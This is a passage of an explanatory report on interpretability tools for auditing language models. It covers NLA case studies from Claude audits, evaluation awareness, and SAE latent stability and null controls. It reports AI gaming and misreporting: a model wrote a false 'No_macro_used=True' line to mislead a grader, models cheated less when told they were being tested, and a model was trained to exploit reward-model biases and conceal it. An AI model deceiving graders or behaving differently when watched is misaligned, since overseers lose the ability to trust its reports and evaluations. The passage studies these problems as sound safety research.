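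This test can't show that the meaning is true, because a false claim remains false when translated into French. Another test deleted one claim at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Training may therefore reward false details on the right topic. For example, if an activation represents Korean royal history, naming the wrong king still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right vector. These differences were averages and were too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

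In the refund case, the verbaliser might describe an activation that represents a reassurance about money as "false reassurance about a refund". The word "false" could come from the activation or be a guess by the verbaliser. The researchers could check claims about a passage by reading the passage, but they had no equivalent check for claims about what a model believes or intends.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 case studies

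Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the researchers compared the descriptions with other evidence:

| Behaviour | NLA descriptions | Other evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answered an English prompt in Russian | The user's first language was Russian | A changed prompt and the training data | Faulty training data caused the switch |
| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491 | The model had worked out 491 in advance | A graph of how SAE latents affected the answer | The model relied on its earlier answer and did not plan to deceive |
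| The model declined to blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario | The scenario seemed constructed | Three experiments on many evaluations | NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested |

The language case has the strongest support. The model answered in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. That evidence doesn't depend on any reading of the activations.

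In the tool case, the graph supports only part of the conclusion. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool replied, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph depends on an SAE, which can introduce errors, but the SAE and the NLA would have to make matching mistakes to agree by accident. The claim that the model didn't plan to deceive has weaker support. It rests on the NLA's output, which mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer.

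To measure awareness of being tested, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the 50 corresponding descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader flagged at least one description. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but even small error rates can add up over 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, independently of each other, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with no awareness, and if it wrongly flagged 1%, it would flag about 39% of them.

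In the first experiment, the researchers compared evaluations with real use. The NLA method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as background noise and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the background rate is 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness of being tested.

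The second experiment steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. The researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, so if they read the activations while steering, the NLA may have been describing a signal they had just added. That would show that an NLA can describe this signal, but not that the signal occurs without steering.

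The third experiment used prompts from 11 evaluations, rewritten to sound more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, lost its exam wording and became a request for help from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. The rewriting may have removed signs of an exam format as well as the model's belief that it was being tested. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), but a model could represent that format without concluding that it is being tested.

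Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The three experiments together make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they don't show whether the model believes it is being tested or only recognizes a familiar format.

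### System cards for later models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, makes a stronger claim about the model's awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the interpretability readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

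This result depends on the tools identifying awareness correctly, the investigator looking at the right parts of each transcript, and the judge being able to tell an influence on the choice from a coincidence. Comparing models also requires the tools to work equally well on each. Suppose awareness shaped a choice in half of the transcripts for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the method detected 64% of these cases in Opus 5 and 86% in Mythos 5.2, it would produce the reported 32% and 43% even though the true rates were the same.

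cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. That matters for what an evaluator can conclude from good behaviour. If an audit of 1,000 independent transcripts found no misconduct, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.3%. Leaving out the 43% in which awareness may have improved the model's behaviour raises the limit to 3/570, or 0.53%. If the method had found only two-thirds of such transcripts, the correct limit would be about 0.85%. Even this figure assumes that the remaining transcripts resemble real use.

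There is some outside evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, this cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). peralice calls the work tentative, and a model that is told about a test may act differently from one that only suspects it. But the comparison doesn't rely on reading the model's internals, so a fault in a dictionary or an NLA can't explain the result.

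An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, used an NLA to interpret a model's intentions. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described the line as an attempt to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The false line is visible in the script, so only the explanation for it depends on the NLA.

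Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a simpler case in Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two resulting vectors made odd answers much more common and worked better than steering with a random vector. This supports the idea that the description captured something that affects the model's choice. However, this evidence came from a different model, and the behaviour was brittle and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

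### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A tool that often makes mistakes can still be good at suggesting where to look. In the language case, the researchers would have lost some time searching the training data if the lead had been false. To rule a problem out, researchers need a tool that would have found the problem if it existed, and the evidence that NLAs can do this is much weaker.

The blackmail evaluation provided a useful check on this, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than a separate grader that looked for such suspicions in the written text. One cause was that the method read only a sample of tokens. If awareness appears in 1% of the tokens in a long response, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. But even tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention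 it, so reading more tokens wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

An NLA can also miss a problem because of the layer it reads. Reward models, which score answers during training, have biases that a model can learn to exploit. The researchers gave AI auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model, agents could trace the model's behavior to reward model biases without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help them do this. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The NLA that the researchers evaluated for Opus 4.6 read a layer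 at about the same depth. The right depth may differ between models, but an auditor who finds nothing at one layer should try others.

Anthropic uses interpretability as part of a case that a danger is absent. One of its risk reports lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among the evidence that a model can't undermine its own alignment assessment. That part of the report also covers exercises with deliberately misaligned models, the model's reliability on complex tasks and its ability to sabotage work. The case therefore doesn't depend on interpretability alone, but a model that recognises tests could distort several of the other kinds of evidence at once.

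Real incidents have also changed these assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of what the company had learned about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had described both alignment problems behind those incidents in earlier system cards, but finding them before release had not been enough to judge how serious they would become.

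Tests on models with a known problem show what an audit can find. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test in which Anthropic's audit methods caught a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hides its aims is harder to catch. To support a claim that a model has no hidden aims, an auditor would need to catch test models that do have them, using the same layers and number of tokens as in the real audit.

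## Repeating a finding with other dictionaries

An auditor who relies on a latent usually takes it from one dictionary, produced by a single training run. Another run with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting weights, may produce different latents. If the "false assurances" latent exists only because of the seed, a safety claim based on it may reflect the SAE's training more than the model.

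### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 512 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 512 in another. Researchers match them by comparing their decoder directions:

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Many papers count a pair as a match if its cosine is 0.7 or above. That is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

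Researchers can pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose latents a₁ and a₂ have these cosines with b₁ and b₂:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With nearest neighbours, both a₁ and a₂ match b₁. The one-to-one method pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.1 instead of 0.9. This leaves a₂ without a match above 0.7. In real dictionaries the two methods usually agree.

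### Same data, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

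Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have none. Some latents must therefore recur reliably across dictionaries, while others almost never do.

The unmatched latents can still be easy to interpret. One tracked abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. Yet its cosine similarity to its assigned counterpart was only 0.10. An evaluator could therefore find a well-labelled latent for a concept in one dictionary but no similar latent in another.

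Agreement between published dictionaries can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so those dictionaries may resemble each other more than independent ones would.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard check, and they measured an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions in TopK dictionaries for a language model. An average cosine differs from a share of matches, so this result doesn't contradict the 30% figure. If 70% of latents matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40, the average would be 0.80 even though three in ten had no good match. The average also ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent is active.

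### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a separate probability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, and varied only the initial weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted the number X of the N = 95 others that contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is:

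p̂ = X / N

A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 has a p̂ of 0.80. The average p̂ was about 0.75. In the paper, a latent is stable if its p̂ is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if its p̂ is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). Depending on which of the paper's comparisons is used, 45% to 52% of latents in this set-up were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

To see which latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random stable latents from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents damaged explained variance and the model's next-token predictions far more. Unstable latents were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But rarity alone can't explain the difference, because the larger unstable group was still active about 1.6 times as often in total.

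Stable and unstable latents also had different labels. Unstable latents mostly tracked surface patterns, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often tracked broader topics or phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

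Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and each SAE may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial data in 32 dimensions, giving 80 concepts their own directions and confining 20 others to a shared plane. Latents for the first group reappeared almost every time, and those for the second about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

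These results make the earlier finding less concerning. An average p̂ of 0.75 means two of these dictionaries share about 75% of their latents by this rule, compared with 30% and 42% in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Part of the gap probably comes from their stricter rule, which also compares encoders, and part from the different models, layers and dictionary sizes. The latents that disappear also seem to matter less in the model's computation, and the next dictionary may hold the same information in another combination of latents, in which case a probe that reads many latents could still find it.

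This is only partly reassuring for safety monitoring. Unstable latents tend to be rare and contribute little to the explained variance, and a latent for false assurances would probably be the same. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report p̂ for latents related to deception, so an evaluator would have to measure it for her own latent. Four new dictionaries give only a rough estimate, since a latent with a true match probability of 0.75 would match in all four 32% of the time.

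Checking whether latents reappear in other dictionaries can also distinguish a trained model from a random one, which label scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across SAEs.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased it because they duplicated information already there, and the researchers could swap these for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

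Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with just one. Leask and colleagues studied real dictionaries and found that a latent for Einstein could be broken down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

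A latent may therefore have no match in a dictionary of another size even though both dictionaries represent the concept. The result also depends on the threshold for a match, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploring the data. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Training more stable dictionaries

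More training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference, as these results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity show:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
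| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

The most stable type of dictionary reconstructed activations worst. The ranking may not hold everywhere, because Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions much better than a standard SAE on small artificial data.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but building it requires training several SAEs first.

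Another method adds a penalty on large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested it on Pythia-70M with three seeds. By a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of working latents that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of latents stopped working, so the number that recurred rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from the dictionary's smaller effective size.

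They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because those 115 had no valid label. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. An evaluator would also want to know whether any of the latents that stopped working represented rare safety concepts.

### The same latent or the same conclusion

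A conclusion can hold in a new dictionary even if the latent it was based on doesn't reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction and on probing with a single latent. But among BatchTopK dictionaries, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

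Those scores are averages over many concepts, so they can't show that a particular claim about deception would hold. Chanin also found that some of the tests are noisy, so an evaluator should measure that noise before attributing a disagreement to the dictionary.

A latent's match in another dictionary can also have a different effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models by removing a latent's contribution, separately removing its match's contribution, and comparing the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. At one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded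 0.7.

A cheaper version compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with perfectly matched activity (ρ = 1) and the best possible r, the error is 1 − c². A pair with c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, and only pairs with c above about 0.87 can pass. This version disagreed with the output test on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

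ρ matters more than c for a monitor, because an alarm depends on when a latent is active. An evaluator who has matched two latents by direction should run both on the same conversations before treating them as the same detector.

Researchers sometimes claim on weak evidence that a conclusion is stable. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that solve physics equations and found that only 1% to 2% of latents matched between SAEs trained with different seeds. The paper argues that its main finding, that removing a latent has a localised effect, still holds, but it supports this by comparing different trained networks rather than different dictionaries for the same network. It also describes the variation as below 0.05 for four of six equations, while the table it cites lists 0.11 to 0.33.

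### Repeating the whole analysis

To test a conclusion, an evaluator should repeat every step that led to it:

1. Write down the claim, the search terms and the standard for success before looking at any new dictionary.
2. Obtain several dictionaries that differ from the original in one known way, such as the seed.
3. In each one, label the latents again and select from them by the same rules, without using the original latent as a guide.
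4. Set the threshold on the same harmless conversations and measure recall on the same held-out cases.
5. Compare the final claims, and only then match latents to find out where any disagreement began.

Suppose she claims that a single labelled latent can catch at least 70% of false assurances at a false positive rate of 1%. She found the latent in dictionary A and repeats the analysis in four others, using 100 known false assurances. These illustrative results show why she should check the claim as well as the latent:

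| Dictionary | Cosine of the closest match to A's latent | Label of the latent selected | Recall | Claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | False assurances to a customer | 78% | Yes |
| B | 0.94 | False promises about money | 76% | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | Claims that a task is finished | 73% | Yes |
| D | 0.91 | Customer complaints | 9% | No |
| E | 0.38 | Broken promises in the news | 14% | No |

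A's latent reappears in B and D, but the claim holds in B and C. In D, the closest match to A's latent might be labelled "reassuring phrases", so her search would miss it. If that latent has a recall of 75%, the labelling caused the failure. In E, she could train one probe on all the latents and another on the raw activations. If only the raw-activation probe works, the dictionary has probably lost the information.

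She should also check whether A and C flag the same replies. If their detections were independent, they would overlap on about 57 of the 100. The overlap could be as high as 73 if both latents track the same thing.

The claim held in two of the four new dictionaries. A doesn't count, because she formed the claim there. Even if the claim had held in all four, the true share of such dictionaries where it holds could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The failures in D and E weaken the claim that anyone who follows this method will end up with a working monitor. They don't make A's monitor useless, since its recall on known cases is still 78%.

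### Faults that all the dictionaries share

Repeating a finding with other dictionaries can expose only faults that vary between them. In the earlier example, two evaluators searched the same dictionary's labels, and the chance that both ended up with a blind monitor was at least 0.1, the chance of a fault they shared. Similarly, the chance that every dictionary gives a wrong result can't fall below the chance of a fault common to all of them, however many the evaluator adds.

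Dictionaries trained with different seeds probably share the fault of absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one does, since the pressure for sparsity is the same for every seed. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because letting more latents be active reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data didn't reliably reduce absorption. Five dictionaries could therefore all have a "deceptive statement" latent that doesn't activate on lies about roles in games, and their agreement would make the evaluator more confident in a monitor that misses those lies.

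A shared training corpus can have the same effect, since every dictionary trained on web pages may lack a latent for a chatbot's false assurances. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that further training Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat conversations raised the cosine similarity between the model's direction for refusing requests and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98.

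The evaluator should therefore choose what to change according to the fault she suspects:

| What changes | Fault it can expose | Fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A latent that depends on the initial weights | Absorption, gaps in the training data |
| Width | Splitting, merged concepts, hedging | Gaps in the training data |
| Architecture | Effects of one sparsity rule, including some absorption | Gaps in the training data |
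| Training data | Concepts that are rare or missing in the original corpus | Absorption |
| Layer | A concept that the original layer represents poorly | Absorption, gaps in the training data |

None of these changes tests the language model that writes the labels. If that model labels every reassurance about money "false", it will do so in all five dictionaries, and the evaluator would need another labelling model or examples marked by people to notice the error. A probe on raw activations uses neither the dictionary nor its labels, so its agreement with a latent is stronger evidence than agreement from a sixth dictionary. But if she tests the probe and the latent on the same marked replies, a mistake in the marks can still mislead her about both.

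## Sensitivity analyses and null controls

Changing the dictionary varies only one of the choices behind a finding. The evaluator also chose a layer, a sparsity level, a threshold, a set of prompts, a language model to write the labels and a method for scoring them. In a sensitivity analysis, she repeats the work with other reasonable choices to see whether her conclusion changes. In a null control, she runs the same analysis on something that should yield no finding, such as random directions, to see what findings it produces anyway.

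### Varying the choices within one pipeline

The researcher first lists the options she would have accepted before seeing any results. Two layers, two labelling models, two ways of averaging scores over tokens and three thresholds give 24 versions of the analysis. She runs all of them, then reports the range of results and how many versions support the claim.

The range doesn't show which choice matters most. Variance decomposition does, by dividing the spread among its sources. Suppose she measures the recall of her "false assurances" monitor with two layers and two labelling models:

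| | Labelling model A | Labelling model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Layer 30 | 70% | 38% | 54% |
| Average | 75% | 39% | 57% |

The averages for the labelling models lie 18 points above and below 57%, which contributes 18² = 324 to the variance. Those for the layers lie 3 points above and below, which contributes 9. Each cell differs by 2 points from what these two effects predict, which adds 4. The labelling model therefore accounts for 324 of 337, or 96% of the variance. She should find out which labels are right before she tries more layers.

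These shares depend on the options she compared. If she had used two nearly identical labelling models, labelling would have had a small share even if both models wrote bad labels.

### How much label scores depend on the pipeline

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, van der Ben and colleagues applied this method to label scores for latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity, which is high if the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that fit its label. They changed one thing at a time:

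- the collection of texts (four, including Wikipedia and computer code)
- the draw, meaning which 10 of a latent's 100 most activating texts they used (five draws)
- the labelling model (two)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of SAE (three)

Their statistical model treats each score as an overall average plus a separate random deviation for each source, and estimates the variance of each deviation. The shares, in percent, were:

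| Score | Model | Texts | Draw | Labelling model | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
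| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together mattered far more than the type of SAE. If two papers report different label scores for two types of SAE, the cause may be the texts they used. The variance estimates are rough because they come from only two labelling models and three types of SAE. The paper's text also gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation in Pythia.

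The shares add up to about 100% without the differences between latents, so they don't show how large the noise is compared with those differences. For that, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is close to 1 if each latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and the researchers call values below 0.5 poor. Detection was the most stable score overall, with ICCs of 0.75 to 0.93 when they changed the labelling model or the wording, but its ICC was only 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus when they changed the draw. The ICC for fuzzing stayed below 0.5 for every change, so they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. In Pythia, however, fuzzing scores averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 across texts and draws, which is close to guessing,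 so there may have been few real differences between latents to measure.

The average score can stay stable while the latents that score well change. Detection scores in Pythia averaged 0.61 to 0.63 in all five draws, but the top ten latents in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance, which for 250 latents is an average of 0.4 in common. An evaluator who picks the ten best-labelled latents could easily get ten different ones from a new draw. Comparing the labels wouldn't reveal this problem. One latent received nearly the same label in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

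Average simulation scores in Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the draws. This spread is strange because each average covers about 240 latents, so luck in choosing texts for individual latents should have mostly cancelled out. Something seems to have shifted all the scores in a draw together. The 50% share for the draw is hard to interpret until someone explains this shift.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several draws as a minimum check. They look for an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. They also want papers to report the texts, the number and choice of examples, the number of draws and the labelling model's version. Their full set of experiments took about 23,000 language-model calls and roughly a day for each model.

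### Whether enough variation undermines any finding

The evaluator should list in advance the variations she will test, because any finding will fail if she tries enough unreasonable ones. For example, any monitor will flag nothing if its threshold is set high enough. She should also report the results of every variation. A claim that holds in 20 of 24 may still be useful, and the four failures show where it doesn't apply.

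Some variation in scores reflects real differences between the texts. A latent's label may score worse on computer code because the latent tracks something that rarely appears in code. The evaluator can then limit her claim to ordinary text. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

An evaluator can more easily make the opposite mistake of varying only things that are unlikely to matter, such as the wording of a label, and then calling her finding robust.

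### Choosing one latent from thousands

A chance finding can look convincing in every version of an analysis if all the versions use the same examples. For example, if an evaluator tests each of the 131,072 latents in a dictionary for deception detection at p < 0.05, about 6,550 will pass even if none of them detects deception.

The best-looking latent will also disappoint on new data. With 50 deceptive and 50 honest replies, the AUROC of a useless latent has a standard error of about 0.058. The largest of 131,072 independent, normally distributed values is typically about 4.4 standard errors above the average, so the best useless latent would have an AUROC of about:

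0.5 + 4.4 × 0.058 ≈ 0.76

On new replies it would fall back to about 0.5. Real latents are correlated and often inactive, so the exact figure would differ.

The simplest remedy is to split the examples, using one part to choose a latent and set its threshold, and the other to test that latent once. For example, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. If the latent fails and the evaluator chooses another, the second part is no longer a fresh test.

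If she wants a list of latents instead of just one, she can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the list that is false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for m tests and a target rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the one in position i with the limit q × i / m.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and select that latent and all those before it.

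Suppose a researcher tests ten latents and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.024, 0.043 and six values above 0.1. With q = 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so she selects three latents. Testing each at p < 0.05 would have given her four. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a single real latent would need a p-value below about 0.0000008 at the same q.

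The procedure requires valid p-values, which are often hard to obtain when many variables overlap. Testing latents one at a time can also select a latent for money just because the deceptive replies mention money more often.

### The knockoff method

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed a method that tests, without p-values, whether a variable adds information that the others don't provide. Without looking at the outcome, researchers create a "knockoff" of each variable, a random imitation with the same pattern of correlations. To pass the test, the real variable has to predict the outcome clearly better than its knockoff.

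Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used this method to find latents related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The dictionary had 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The steps were:

1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activity.
2. Generate a knockoff for each.
3. Fit one logistic regression to all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero.
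4. For each latent, calculate W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select every latent with W ≥ t.

A latent that adds no information about sentiment is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score below their knockoffs by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many such latents score above theirs by at least t. With q = 0.1, the threshold t was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored below their knockoffs by at least that margin.

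The guarantee that the false discovery rate is at most 10% depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar assumed a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and are usually zero. One of the selected latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff imitates such a latent poorly, so the true rate could exceed 10%.

The step that keeps only the most active latents doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't favour sentiment. But it discards 98% of the dictionary, probably including any latent for false assurances. The paper also concludes that the 75% of tested latents it did not select carry no relevant signal, but some may carry a weak signal or duplicate a selected latent.

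Even sound selection of a latent doesn't show what it does in the model. Guo and colleagues removed single latents and measured the change in the model's answer. Linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the activations.

### What each null control exposes

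In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similar checks for interpretability, using a p-value calculated from B null runs:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1)

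Twenty null runs, in which the deceptive and honest labels are assigned at random, can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048. Each run has to repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best latent. If the best latent typically reaches an AUROC of 0.76 in these runs, an AUROC of 0.80 with the real labels is much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 0.5.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Fault it exposes |
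|---|---|---|
| Shuffled marks | Reassigns "deceptive" and "honest" at random among conversations | The search finds a good-looking detector in any data |
| Shuffled written labels | Gives each latent the label of another and scores it again | A vague label scores well on almost any latent |
| Random directions | Steers with them at equal strength | Any push of that size has the same effect |
| Frozen dictionary | Fixes part of an SAE at random values during training | The score doesn't depend on what that part learned |
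| Untrained model | Repeats the analysis on a model with random weights | The text and the model's architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Inserted cue words | Adds the latent's top tokens to honest replies | The latent tracks words instead of the concept |

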